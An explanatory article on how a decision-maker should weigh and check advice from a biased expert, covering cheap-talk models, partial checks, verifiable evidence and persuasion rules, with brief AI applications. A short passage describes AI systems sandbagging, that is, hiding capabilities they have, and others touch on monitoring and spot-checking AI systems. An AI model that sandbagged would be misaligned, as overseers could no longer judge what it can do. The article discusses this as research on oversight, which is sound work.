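# Partial verification of expert advice and when to override it

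## The problem, and what advice is worth when it cannot be checked

Partial verification of expert advice is a problem for a decision-maker who relies on a better-informed expert but can confirm only part of what he tells her. Suppose the head of a company must decide whether to build a new plant. Her consultant reports that demand in the region is growing, that construction will take two years, and that the local grid can carry the load. He also expects to win the contract to manage the construction, so he wants the plant built whether or not it would be profitable. She has time only to phone the grid operator before she decides. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) use a similar consultant as a motivating example in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, along with an employer who can interview only one of a candidate's two previous bosses.

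Conflicts like this are common. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, cite research on division managers who steer headquarters into funding too many projects, estate agents who steer homeowners into selling too quickly and too cheaply, and obstetricians who steer patients into too many caesareans.

Papers use many names for the same two parties. Here the *principal* is the party who makes the decision and bears its consequences, and the *expert* is the better-informed person or AI system that advises her. The *state* is the fact about the world that determines which action is best for the principal (in the example, whether the plant would be profitable). The expert's *bias* is the gap between the action he wants and the action she would want if she knew the state. To *override* the expert is to take an action other than the one he recommends.

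A principal who knows that her expert has a bias will discount what he tells her. The expert will anticipate the discount and adjust his words, and she will anticipate that. In an *equilibrium*, neither has a reason to adjust further. The expert's way of choosing his words is best for him given how she responds, and her response is best for her given what she can infer about the state from his words, knowing how he chooses them.

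*Commitment* is the principal's ability to bind herself in advance to a rule for checking and deciding, even if she would later prefer to break it. Suppose she announces that she will reject the plant if she catches the consultant in a single false claim. She then finds that he overstated the growth in demand, but the plant still looks profitable on the corrected figure. Without commitment she builds it anyway, and a consultant who foresees this has no reason to fear the threat. If she is bound, for example by a procurement rule that the board enforces, she rejects the plant even though she would now rather build it. The consultant is careful beforehand because he expects this.

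### An expert who always wants the same answer

Without the telephone, the principal can check nothing. The consultant's advice is then *cheap talk*, meaning that he loses nothing by giving it and nobody can prove or disprove it. She can build or not build, and he wants her to build in every state. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) starts from the same situation. Its examples are a salesperson who wants the sale whatever the quality of the product, a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the facts, and a politician who wants the vote.

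In this situation the consultant's advice has no effect on the principal's decision. Let p(m) be the probability that she builds after hearing message m. If one message gave a higher probability than another, the consultant would never send the other, because he wants the plant built in every state. All the messages he does send must therefore lead to the same probability of building. The state can affect her decision only through his message, so she is as likely to build when the plant would fail as when it would succeed.

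The principal therefore has only her initial beliefs to go on. Suppose a good plant earns 4 million, a bad one loses 6 million, and the two are equally likely. A plant then loses 1 million on average, so she never builds and earns nothing. If she knew whether each plant was good, she would build only the good ones and earn 2 million on average. The consultant is also worse off, since he gets no plant but would get one half of the time if she could believe him. Even when he sincerely recommends a good plant, she cannot rely on his advice, because she knows he would have said the same about a bad one.

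Committing in advance to a rule for turning messages into decisions does not help her here. Whatever rule she promises, the consultant will send the message it rewards most, whether the state is good or bad.

### An expert who wants somewhat more than the principal

Advice that cannot be checked is more useful when the decision is a matter of degree and the two parties' interests are closer. The standard treatment is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which economists usually call the Crawford–Sobel model. Suppose the consultant now advises on how large the plant should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The state s is the best size for the principal, and before she hears from him she considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. She chooses a size a and suffers a loss of (a − s)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss. The consultant's loss is (a − s −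 b)², so he wants a plant larger than her ideal by a fixed amount b, his bias. She knows b but not s.

Fully honest reporting cannot last in this setting. If she took every report at face value, a consultant who saw that s was 0.5 would report 0.5 + b and get the plant he wants. If she learned to subtract b from each report, he would add 2b, and each further correction would lead him to exaggerate more.

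Vague reports can remain credible because they make it hard to exaggerate by a small amount. Suppose the consultant can say only "small" or "large". If he wants a slightly larger plant than the truth warrants, he must choose between one that is somewhat smaller than he wants and one that may be much too large.

The position of the line between "small" and "large" matters. If the bias is 0.1 and the line is at 0.5, the principal would choose 0.25, the middle of the lower half, on hearing "small", and 0.75 on hearing "large". But a consultant who sees a state of 0.45 wants a plant of size 0.55. That is 0.20 away from 0.75 and 0.30 away from 0.25, so he says "large". He would do the same for any state between 0.4 and 0.5, and the principal, working this out, would no longer take "large" to mean a state above 0.5.

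For a line at t to hold, a consultant who sees exactly t must be indifferent between the two responses. The principal responds with the midpoints of the two intervals, t/2 and (1 + t)/2. He is indifferent when the size he wants, t + b, lies halfway between them:

t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the line falls at 0.3. The principal chooses 0.15 on hearing "small" and 0.65 on hearing "large". A consultant who sees a state of 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices.

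Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, give the principal's expected loss in this case as 37/1200, or about 0.031. The state falls in an interval of length ℓ with probability ℓ, and her average squared error within it is ℓ²/12, so the interval contributes ℓ³/12 to the expected loss. The intervals here have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, so the total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 37/1200. If she ignored the consultant and always chose 0.5, her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The advice therefore removes 63% of the loss, even though she cannot check it and knows that the consultant is biased.

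"Small" is the more useful report to her because it narrows the state to an interval of length 0.3, while "large" leaves an interval of length 0.7. The consultant has an interest in reporting a higher state, so a report that goes against that interest can be more precise and still be credible.

The line moves down as the bias b grows, and it reaches zero when b is 1/4. At that point the consultant would say "large" in every state, and the principal learns nothing. Smaller biases can allow more than two reports. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general pattern. Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, and N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Three intervals need a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083, so a bias of 0.1 allows only two. The table applies these rules to a range of biases, using the equilibrium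 with the most intervals for each.

| Bias b | Intervals | Principal's expected loss | Reduction against ignoring the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 | 68% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 58% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 0% |

Sobel and Crawford prove that every equilibrium has this interval form under much more general conditions than those of this example. In effect, the expert reports only which interval the state lies in.

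Their model usually has several equilibria. There is always one in which nobody communicates, since an expert whom the principal ignores has no reason to choose his words with care, and the principal is right to ignore careless words. They show that, under some further assumptions, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, judged before the expert learns the state. If the two settle on that one, the principal does better the closer their preferences are. But nothing in the model guarantees that they will, and a suspicious principal and a discouraged expert may stay in the equilibrium where nobody communicates.

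The expert would also benefit from being believed. In every equilibrium of this example, his expected loss exceeds the principal's by b². With a bias of 0.1, he loses 0.093 on average if she ignores him and 0.041 if they use the two intervals. If he could make himself always report the exact state, and she knew it, he would lose only 0.01. He would therefore promise honesty before learning the state, but she can't rely on that promise because he would rather exaggerate once he has learned it.

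### How far to trust the baseline

With a single, error-free message, the lowest possible loss at a bias of 0.1 is 0.031, but a slightly lower loss is possible without checking. Blume and colleagues introduce a 1 in 126 chance that the message gets garbled on its way to the principal. She must then allow for error when she hears a low report, so she chooses a somewhat larger plant than the report alone would justify. This suits the expert and makes him more willing to give low reports. The resulting equilibrium has three intervals and an expected loss of 0.030.

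Commitment also helps in this setting, unlike in the case with two actions. Blume and colleagues cite work by Goltsman and coauthors on a principal who commits to letting an arbitrator decide based on the expert's reports. She does strictly better than in any equilibrium where she makes the decision herself, even with a mediator to pass on the messages. She can also give up control in advance by delegating, which lets the expert make the decision within limits.

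Actual advisers often reveal more than the equilibrium predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people transmit less information as interests diverge, as the model predicts, but often more than in its most informative equilibrium. In their own preprint, they put eight large language models in the expert's position, with the payoffs described above and biases of up to 0.12. They scored the messages from 0 (revealing nothing about the state) to 1 (revealing it fully). Excluding one model that too often broke the required format, the models averaged between 0.82 and 0.96 at the positive biases, compared with equilibrium values between 0.18 and 0.53. Under the ordinary prompts, the models typically reported the state plus their bias, so a principal who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the truth.

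Inability does not seem to explain this. When a prompt stated how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The implications for a principal who depends on such a system are less clear. The bias in these experiments came from a sentence in the prompt, and the researchers knew its exact size. A principal who does not know the bias cannot subtract it, and an expert who learns that she subtracts it has a reason to exaggerate further. The equilibrium is probably more useful as a guide to what she can count on from a strategic expert than as a forecast of what any particular adviser will say.

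Another doubt concerns the assumption that the expert knows only one thing the principal does not. In the plant example, if she learned which size the consultant privately favours, she could subtract b to find her own ideal size. Aybas and Callander argue that much real expertise does not work like this. A patient who learns which treatment the doctor prefers still cannot work out which one he would prefer himself. They study a principal with a continuous range of actions whose outcomes follow an irregular random path that only the expert can see. From a recommendation, she learns what the recommended action will bring but only a little about nearby actions, so she cannot fully predict what will happen if she departs from the advice. They find an equilibrium in which she accepts the recommendation even though she knows it serves the expert's interests, and the outcome is the one he would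 have chosen with full authority over the decision. Their main result assumes that the expert's favourite outcome is better for her than the status quo. Within that limit, an expert in a complex field can be precise and still get his way, whereas in the simpler model he has to be vague and the principal makes the final choice in her own interests.

In all of these models, the principal can rely only on the expert's words and her knowledge of his motives. The head of the company in the opening example can also telephone the grid operator, though she cannot confirm the forecast of demand. How much of what she loses to the consultant's bias can she recover through this limited ability to check?

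## How the result of a partial check should change the decision

Suppose the head of the company telephones the grid operator to ask whether the grid can carry the load. The proposal passes the check if he says it can and fails if he says it cannot. A pass does not prove that the plant would be profitable, because the forecast of demand may still be wrong. To judge how much weight a pass deserves, she needs two numbers. The *detection rate* d is the probability that a bad proposal fails the check, and the *false alarm rate* f is the probability that a good one does.

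The detection rate can be low even if the operator never makes a mistake. If a third of unprofitable plants lose money because of the grid and the rest because of weak demand, accurate answers about the grid will detect only that third.

Assume for now that the consultant gives the same advice whether or not he expects a check, although a strategic expert may well change it. Let p be the probability that the plant is good before she telephones, G the gain from building a good plant, and L the loss from building a bad one. The plant is good and passes with probability p(1 − f), and it is bad and passes with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). After a pass, she should build only if

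p(1 − f)G ≥ (1 − p)(1 − d)L.

After a failure, the same reasoning tells her to override the consultant unless pfG is at least (1 − p)dL.

If p = 0.4, G = L = 1 and f = 0, building without the call loses 0.2 on average, so she does not build. After a pass she should build only if 0.4 is at least 0.6(1 − d), which requires a detection rate of at least 1/3. With d = 0.2, a pass raises the probability of a good plant from 40% to 45%, below the 50% she needs. She would turn the plant down whatever the operator told her, so the call is worth nothing. With d = 0.5, a pass raises the probability to 57% and she builds. Her expected payoff before she calls is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and since she would earn nothing without the check, it is worth 0.1.

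In the earlier plant example, with a gain of 4 million, a loss of 6 million and even odds, the required detection rate is again 1/3. The prior and the stakes affect this rate only through the ratio pG/((1 − p)L), which is 2/3 in both cases. If the check catches half of the bad plants, she earns 0.5 million on average. She would earn 2 million if she knew which plants were good, so the check recovers only a quarter of what she loses by being unable to trust the consultant. The consultant also benefits, since she now builds three-quarters of the plants he proposes instead of none.

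A principal who starts out favourable to the proposal would build without any check. With p = 0.7 and G = L = 1, she would earn 0.40 on average. If d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, building only after a pass earns her 0.63 − 0.15 = 0.48, because she avoids 0.15 in losses from bad plants and gives up 0.07 in gains from good ones. If the false alarm rate were above about 0.21, she would give up more from good plants than she saved on bad ones, so she should build even after a failure, and the check would again be worth nothing.

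A check therefore has value only if one of its results would change her decision. If she is inclined to reject the advice, she needs a detection rate high enough that a pass would justify accepting it. If she is inclined to accept it, she needs false alarms to be rare enough, relative to detections, that a failure would justify rejecting it.

### When the override should be partial

If she is only deciding whether to build the plant, she has to either follow the recommendation or reject it. If she is choosing the plant's size, she can also move part of the way towards the recommendation.

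Suppose the consultant recommends a size r between 0 and 1, and her loss is again the squared error. With probability q the recommendation is sound and r is the best size. Otherwise it has nothing to do with the facts, and r is a random draw from the distribution that describes her initial beliefs, with mean m. Under squared-error loss, her best choice is the average of the best size given everything she knows, which is

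qr + (1 − q)m.

Suppose a decision-maker would choose m = 0.5 without advice, an expert recommends 0.9, and the probability that his recommendation is sound is q = 0.6. She should choose 0.74. Now add a check that passes every sound recommendation and half of the unsound ones. A pass raises q to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, so she should choose 0.80. A failure reduces q to zero, so she should go back to 0.5.

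If we set her expected loss from ignoring the consultant at 1, her loss is 0.80 when she follows him outright, 0.64 when she uses the weighted average, and 0.55 when she combines the weighted average with the check. At q = 0.5, following him outright is no better than ignoring him, but the weighted average still cuts her loss by a quarter. Even a weak check helps here, because every change in q moves the best size a little. A detection rate of 0.1 lowers her loss from 0.64 to 0.625.

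In the build-or-not problem, the expected payoff from building rises linearly with the probability that the plant is good. Not building is best below a threshold probability and building is best above it, and choosing between them at random never beats the better choice. A half-size plant wouldn't beat it either if it earned half as much when good and lost half as much when bad. Partial override helps when large errors do disproportionately more harm than small ones.

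The weight q is the same for every recommendation only because unsound advice is no more likely to be extreme than sound advice. If an expert distorts his reports in a known direction, extreme reports are more suspect, and it may be better to clip them than to shrink all reports by the same proportion.

### Checks that share a blind spot

She might telephone three people instead of one. Suppose each check catches half of the bad plants and never rejects a good one. If the checks' errors are independent, all three miss a bad plant with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, and her expected earnings in the plant example rise from 0.5 million to about 1.6 million. If all three people rely on the same load forecast, they miss the same plants, so the second and third calls add nothing and the three checks together still miss 50% of the bad plants.

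Most cases probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose half of the bad plants have visible flaws, which each check catches with probability 0.75, and half have hidden flaws, which each check catches with probability 0.25. One check still catches half of all bad plants, but 22% get past all three checks. The second check catches 37.5% of the bad plants that passed the first, and the third catches only 30% of those that passed both, because most of the remaining bad plants have hidden flaws. A principal who assumed that every check misses 50% of the bad plants it examines would estimate that only 12.5% get past all three, and would be too confident in the plants that passed.

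False alarms also accumulate. If she runs three independent checks in the earlier case (p = 0.7, d = 0.5 and f = 0.1) and rejects after any failure, she rejects 27% of good plants and earns 0.47, slightly less than with a single check. If she rejects only after two or more failures, she earns 0.53. With more checks, she should therefore be more lenient about any one failure.

### Four kinds of partial verification

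Researchers use the word "verification" for several quite different powers.

The principal may be able to see one part of the state, as when she telephones the grid operator. Carroll and Egorov study a receiver who can verify one dimension of what the sender knows and can choose which one after hearing his message. They mention a personnel manager who can test only a few of a candidate's skills. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, ran a laboratory experiment on a similar situation, in which the message had two parts and the receiver could verify only one.

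She may instead learn whether a particular statement is true, in which case what she learns depends on what the expert chose to say. "Demand grew last year" may be true of a plant that will lose money, so confirming it can tell her little. In some models she catches a false statement only some of the time. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (Brânzei and Procaccia, 2014) describes work by Caragiannis and coauthors in which the chance of catching a lie depends on both the truth and what the expert reports.

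A third possibility is a noisy signal correlated with the state, such as the profits of a similar plant nearby. The signal can be misleading whether the proposal is good or bad, so neither result is conclusive.

Finally, the facts may limit which lies the expert can tell. If the consultant must support his forecast with signed customer orders, he can leave some out but cannot forge any. The decision-maker runs no test and learns from what he is able to submit. In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, Tian (2026) reserves "verification" for such limits and uses "monitoring" for any technology that produces evidence about the state or the expert's behaviour. Tian adds that an evaluation of an AI system can serve as either.

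The override inequality works for any result the principal can observe, provided she knows how likely that result is for good and for bad proposals. When the expert is limited in which lies he can tell, those probabilities depend on what he chooses to submit, so she first has to work out which message is best for him.

### When the expert can tell only some lies

Green and Laffont (1986) introduced the standard model in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*. In state θ, the expert can send only messages from a set M(θ), which always includes the true report. The principal commits to a rule that assigns a decision to each message, and the expert sends whichever available message leads to the decision he likes best. Cheap talk is the special case in which the expert can send every message in every state.

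Economists usually simplify such problems with the *revelation principle*. If the expert can send any message in any state, then for every rule the principal could use, there is one that achieves the same result and makes honesty his best choice, so she only needs to consider rules of this kind. Green and Laffont showed that this simplification can fail when the true state limits which messages the expert can send.

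*Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) sets out an example with three states. In the plant case, a site is weak, fair or strong, and the consultant can exaggerate by one step at most. He can present a weak site as fair or a fair one as strong, but he can't document a claim that a weak site is strong. The principal wants to build only on fair and strong sites. If she builds whenever he reports "fair", he will report weak sites as fair and she will build on those too. If she builds only when he reports "strong", he will report fair sites as strong, and she will build on the fair and strong sites but not the weak ones. The second rule works because she expects him to exaggerate, and no rule that rewards honesty would give her the same result.

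With cheap talk, discounting the consultant's reports only led him to exaggerate more. Here he can exaggerate by only one step, so the principal can discount his reports without that happening. In this example, she does not even need to commit to a decision rule in advance. When she hears "fair", she can infer that the site is weak, since he would have called a fair site strong. She does not want to build on a weak site.

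The revelation principle holds under what Green and Laffont call the *nested range condition*. The condition requires that if the expert can claim B when the truth is A, and C when the truth is B, he can also claim C when the truth is A. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) contains a short proof that the condition is enough when the expert ranks the decisions the same way in every state. The proof replaces any given rule with one that gives each state the best decision he could have obtained there under the old rule, by misreporting if necessary. If he can claim B when the truth is A, then under the condition he can say in A everything he could say in B. The new rule therefore gives him at least as good a decision in A as in B, so he gains nothing by lying. The case with three kinds of site violates the condition, because he can claim one step above the truth but not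 two.

The condition holds when an expert can hide evidence but not fabricate it, because an expert who can withhold one signed order, and then another, can withhold both. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) studies a similar setting, in which agents cannot oversell their projects. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) derive a revelation principle for AI agents from a similar asymmetry, that an AI system can hide a capability but cannot fake one it lacks. A system that completes a task has shown that it can do the task, but one that fails may be unable to do it or may be *sandbagging*, which means pretending to be less capable than it is.

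The condition is still quite demanding. Singh and Wittman (2001) argue that it may be too restrictive. It fails when an expert can exaggerate a little but not a lot, which seems common. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, prove that when the condition fails, finding the principal's best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of states grows. This holds even with only two decisions and an expert who ranks them the same way in every state.

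Strausz restores the principle by making the evidence part of the decision. The consultant is first free to report any kind of site, and the rule then specifies both whether the decision maker builds and which documents he must produce. If he says "fair", she builds on condition that he produces the documents for "strong". He can then describe a fair site honestly but cannot get a weak one built. Strausz also shows that if some outcome is bad for the expert in every state, the decision maker can do as well with a rule that only attaches decisions to messages, because she can attach that outcome to any message she wants to discourage. Here, that outcome is refusing the plant.

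She also doesn't need to rule out every lie. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo, 2019) calls a false report harmless if the expert could never gain from making it, and examines which other false reports the principal must be able to prevent or penalise. A consultant who wants the plant has no reason to understate demand, so the principal can leave understatement unchecked. The paper cites a result about a government that auctions business licences and can verify only that a winner has enough goods in stock. This check can replace payments as an incentive for honesty if each company wants one particular bundle of licences, but not if companies are interested in two or more bundles.

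### An expert who chooses what to learn

All of this takes the expert's knowledge as given. In practice, the expert also decides what to investigate and when to stop, usually without the principal seeing. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) keeps Green and Laffont's idea that what the expert knows limits what he can say, but lets him choose in secret what to learn.

Escudé's main example also applies to the decision about the plant. Both parties initially believe there is a 25% chance that conditions are good. The principal builds nothing if she puts that chance below 40%, a small plant if she puts it at 40% or more but below 80%, and a large plant if she puts it at 80% or more. These outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3 to the consultant. He can investigate as thoroughly as he likes at no cost, but the beliefs he may end up with must average 25%. If his findings put the chance of good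 conditions at 50% or more, he can obtain a certificate that proves only that the chance is at least 50%. He can always stay silent.

If she could watch him investigate, he would choose a study that either rules out good conditions or raises their probability to exactly 80%. The favourable result would come up 31% of the time and give him an expected payoff of 0.94. If she cannot watch, he could choose a study whose favourable result raises the probability to only 70%. That result would come up 36% of the time and earn the same certificate. She foresees this, so she cannot take the certificate to mean more than the 50% it proves. He therefore runs a study that either rules out good conditions or raises their probability to 50%. He obtains the certificate half of the time, she builds a small plant when he does, and his expected payoff falls to 0.5. She learns everything he finds out, but he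 finds out less than he would if she were watching.

Escudé proves that this pattern holds generally when there are two states and the expert always prefers the decision-maker to be more optimistic. In any equilibrium where changes in her belief matter to him, she reads each of his messages as sceptically as the evidence allows, and he reveals everything he has learned. Every equilibrium takes this form if he has a message that would leave him better off than her initial belief does, even when she reads it that sceptically. If he has no such message, there is an equilibrium in which he learns nothing, and no other equilibrium is better for him.

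A stricter certificate can help both parties. If he can also prove a probability of 90%, he aims for that instead, his payoff rises to 0.83, and she is better informed. But the option to prove more can hurt him. Suppose the initial belief is 50%, a small plant is worth 2 to him, and he can prove nothing. He learns nothing, she builds the small plant, and he gets 2. If he can now prove 90% but stays silent, she suspects that he looked for good news and failed, so she builds nothing. His payoff falls to 1.67.

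The principal does best to give credit only for conclusive proof that conditions are good and to treat every weaker claim as unverified. The consultant then has no reason to stop short of certainty, so he learns the state and reveals it, as long as her certainty is worth more to him than her initial belief. If she also accepted certificates showing a 90% chance of good conditions in the main example, he would stop there, because they would earn him 0.83 on average, compared with 0.75 for conclusive proof. An extra source of evidence could never leave her worse off if his behaviour were fixed, but here it can, because it changes what he looks for.

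This advice assumes that the expert can learn anything at no cost. If no study could settle the question, the expert could never produce conclusive proof, and a principal who insisted on it would get only cheap talk.

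## Choosing which part of the advice to check

So far, the head of the company could phone only the grid operator. Suppose she could instead phone a large customer to confirm the demand forecast, but has time for only one call. The consultant knows what each would tell her. He wants the plant whatever the facts are, so his word alone cannot influence her, but it may still help her choose whom to call.

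Glazer and Rubinstein work out her best rule. In their model, the site has independent scores for demand and the grid, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The plant is worth building if the scores add up to at least 1. She can make only one call, which is free and reveals one score exactly. She regards building on a bad site and rejecting a good one as equally serious, so she wants to minimize the probability of error.

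If she ignores the consultant, the best she can do is ask about one score, say demand, and build if it is at least 1/2. If the demand score were 0.7, she would build, which would be wrong if the grid score were below 0.3. Averaged over all demand scores, her probability of error is 1/4.

She could let the consultant choose the call and keep the bar at 1/2. He would direct her to the higher score. She would then never reject a good site, since two scores that add up to 1 cannot both be below 1/2. But she would build on half of the bad sites, and her probability of error would still be 1/4.

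She does better if she also raises the bar. With a bar of z, the probability that she wrongly rejects a good site because both scores are below z is (2z − 1)²/2, and the probability that she wrongly builds on a bad site because one score is above z is (1 − z)². The total is smallest at z = 2/3, where it is 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6. A score of 0.6 would favor building if she had picked the call herself, but it counts against building when the consultant picked it, because the other score must be lower.

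### Why no rule does better

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that 1/6 is the minimum with what they call the *L-principle*. Take a good site with scores (i, j), a bad site (i, s) with the same demand score, and a bad site (t, j) with the same grid score. Plotted on a graph, the three points form an L. Let e be the probability that she makes the wrong decision at a given site, when the consultant says whatever serves him best. Then for any rule she could use,

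e(i, j) + e(i, s) + e(t, j) ≥ 1.

To prove this, let m be the message that gives the consultant the best chance at the good site. After hearing m, she builds without calling anyone with probability a₀. With probability a₁ she asks about demand and builds if the answer is i, and with probability a₂ she asks about the grid and builds if the answer is j. At the good site she errs whenever she does not build, so e(i, j) = 1 − a₀ − a₁ − a₂.

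At the bad site (i, s), the consultant can also send m. A call about demand would again give the answer i, so she builds with probability at least a₀ + a₁. Likewise, at (t, j) she builds with probability at least a₀ + a₂. The three errors therefore add up to at least 1 + a₀, and so to at least 1. She must either turn down the good site or accept it on evidence she could also have received at one or more of the bad sites.

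When a good site has both scores below 2/3, lowering either score by 1/3 gives a bad site, so the good site forms an L with two bad ones. These good sites have a total probability of 1/18 and no two of their Ls overlap, so the errors across these Ls must total at least 1/18. Two more families of Ls have the same size and do not overlap with the first or with each other. The total error is therefore at least 3/18, or 1/6, which the rule with a bar of 2/3 achieves.

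Whenever the number of possible states is finite, she can also use the principle to find the smallest total error by linear programming, with the inequality for every L as a constraint. Glazer and Rubinstein show that some rule always achieves that minimum.

### When to choose the check at random

The rule with a bar of 2/3 involves no randomness. A fixed rule like this is best whenever the two scores are uniform, a higher score always favours building, and the bad sites form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two bad sites is also bad. In other cases, she may do better if the consultant cannot predict what she will check.

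Suppose a site has three aspects, each equally likely to be good or bad, and is worth building on if at least two are good. She asks the consultant to name two good aspects, tosses a coin to decide which one to check, and builds if it is good. If at least two aspects are good, he names two good ones and she always builds. If none are good, she never builds. If exactly one is good, he names it and a bad one, and she builds half of the time. Exactly one aspect is good in three of the eight equally likely states, so her probability of error is 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/16.

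Without the coin, her probability of error is at least 2/8. The L-principle implies that the error probabilities in the eight states add up to at least 1.5. A fixed rule is either always right or always wrong in a given state, so it must be wrong in at least two states. She can reach this minimum by building if the consultant can show that either of the first two aspects is good.

Choosing at random what to check can help even more when neither aspect is informative alone. In another of their examples, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to examine only one of them. Suppose each testimony can take ten equally likely forms. If the judge always accepts the claim, he is wrong 10% of the time, and the best fixed rule reduces this only to 9%. But he can make the lawyer state what both witnesses said, examine one at random, and accept the claim if that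 statement is correct. A lawyer whose witnesses agree must misstate one testimony, and the judge catches him half the time, so the error rate falls to 5%. The lawyer has to commit to two statements although the judge will verify only one, and spot checks of an AI system's reasoning rely on a similar effect.

The method fails if the lawyer claims that the witnesses agree. With a random check, the judge would accept that claim in half of the many cases where they disagree. When there are three or more possible forms, the judge can do no better than reject every such claim.

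With three forms, rejecting every claim of agreement is wrong 1/3 of the time. The principal can do at least this well in any problem with two aspects. If a share δ of the states justify acceptance, she can reject everything, with an error of δ, or require a full report and verify one aspect at random. An expert in a bad state must lie about at least one aspect to make the state look good, so random checking catches him at least half of the time and her error is at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these two errors is never more than 1/3. Glazer and Rubinstein also show that with two aspects and a finite number of states, she never needs more randomness than a fair coin flip.

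### Whether she would keep to the rule

These rules seem to require commitment, since what the consultant says may make the principal want to depart from them. In the example with two scores, she would not want to depart from the rule. When he directs her to a score of t, she infers that the other score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and t. The site is good if the other score is at least 1 − t, which has probability 2 − 1/t when t is above 1/2. This probability exceeds one half exactly when t is above 2/3, so she would choose the same threshold after hearing him.

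The rule for three aspects also still holds. If the consultant breaks ties at random and the checked aspect is good, the site is worth building on with probability 8/11. If the aspect is bad, the site is certainly not worth building on.

For any problem with two aspects and finitely many states, Glazer and Rubinstein construct an optimal rule and a way for the expert to spread his false claims across messages, such that each is a best response to the other. The decision maker can therefore obtain her best payoff without commitment, but is not guaranteed to, because the same game usually has other equilibria that are worse for her.

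A similar result holds when the expert presents the evidence himself and the listener makes no checks of her own. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) study this case in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*. The listener gains nothing from randomising, but which evidence she accepts matters a great deal. In one example, five facts are each equally likely to favour the expert or not, and he can present two. The listener wants to accept if at least three favour him. If any two favourable facts persuade her, she is wrong in 10 of the 32 states. She can instead split the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and require two favourable facts from the same group. Any three favourable facts must include such a pair, so she still accepts whenever she should, but she is now wrong in only 4 states. The grouping can be arbitrary, as long as the expert doesn't choose it.

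With three possible decisions, the principal may need to commit to a rule after all. The same paper gives a counterexample that can be applied to the plant decision. Demand is strong with probability 0.4 and modest with probability 0.6. The consultant can prove that demand is modest but cannot prove that it is strong, and he prefers a large plant to a small one and a small one to none. The principal gains 1 from a plant of the right size and loses 1 from one of the wrong size. Her best rule is to build a small plant if he proves that demand is modest and otherwise to build nothing, which gives her an expected payoff of 0.6. But if he offers no proof under this rule, she can infer that demand is strong and would rather build a large plant. If he expects her to do that, he will withhold the proof when demand is modest. Without commitment, her expected payoff is therefore 0.2.

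An expert who chooses which facts to reveal can also use that choice for his own ends. *Selected Facts*, a preliminary draft by Antic and Chakraborty (2022), considers an expert who must reveal a minimum number of true facts but chooses which ones. Suppose all states are equally likely and the principal follows any recommendation that is at least as likely to be right as wrong. The expert then gets his ideal decision in every state if he can pair each state where he and the principal disagree with its own state where both favour acceptance, and the facts he reveals are true in both states. The principal sees only those facts, so she cannot tell the paired states apart and has no reason to overrule him. The more facts he has to reveal, the harder this pairing becomes.

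### Letting the expert direct the check

Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule that serves the principal best. Ball and Gao ask what the expert can gain from talking when the principal cannot commit to a rule. They assume that each attribute of a proposal is good or bad, that all attributes matter equally, and that the principal has no reason beforehand to expect one to be better than another.

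In a *top-k equilibrium*, the expert names the k best attributes out of N, breaking ties at random. The principal checks one of the k at random and accepts if it is good. The rule for three aspects described above works the same way, with k = 2.

Ball and Gao illustrate this with four attributes, of which 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 are good with equal probability. If j are good, the one she checks is good with probability j/k when j is less than k, and with certainty otherwise. For k = 1, the probabilities for j = 0 to 4 are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.8. For k = 2 they are 0, 1/2, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.7, and for k = 3 they are 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, which average 0.6. She checks one of the four at random if the expert says nothing useful, and finds it good half the time.

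Suppose each good attribute adds 1 million to the value of the plant. The table shows the building costs at which each equilibrium exists, calculated from their formulas. It also shows the principal's expected profit if the plant costs 1.5 million.

| What the expert names | Probability that she builds | Building costs at which the equilibrium exists (millions) | Her expected profit at a cost of 1.5 million |
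|---|---|---|---|
| The best attribute | 0.8 | 0 to 1.67 | 0.80 million |
| The best two | 0.7 | 0.33 to 2.00 | 0.85 million |
| The best three | 0.6 | 0.67 to 2.33 | 0.83 million |
| Nothing useful (random check) | 0.5 | 1 to 3 | 0.75 million |

At this cost, she does better with any of the three directed checks than with a random one, even though the expert only wants the plant built. She would earn 0.90 million if she knew everything, so naming the best two gives her two-thirds of the difference between what she earns with a random check and what she would earn with full knowledge.

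A random check rejects too many good plants. At a cost of 1.5 million, the plant is worth building if it has at least two good attributes. A random check passes only half of the plants with two good attributes and three-quarters of those with three. When the expert names the best two attributes, all of these plants pass. The chance that a plant with one good attribute passes also rises, from 1/4 to 1/2, but building such a plant loses her only 0.5 million.

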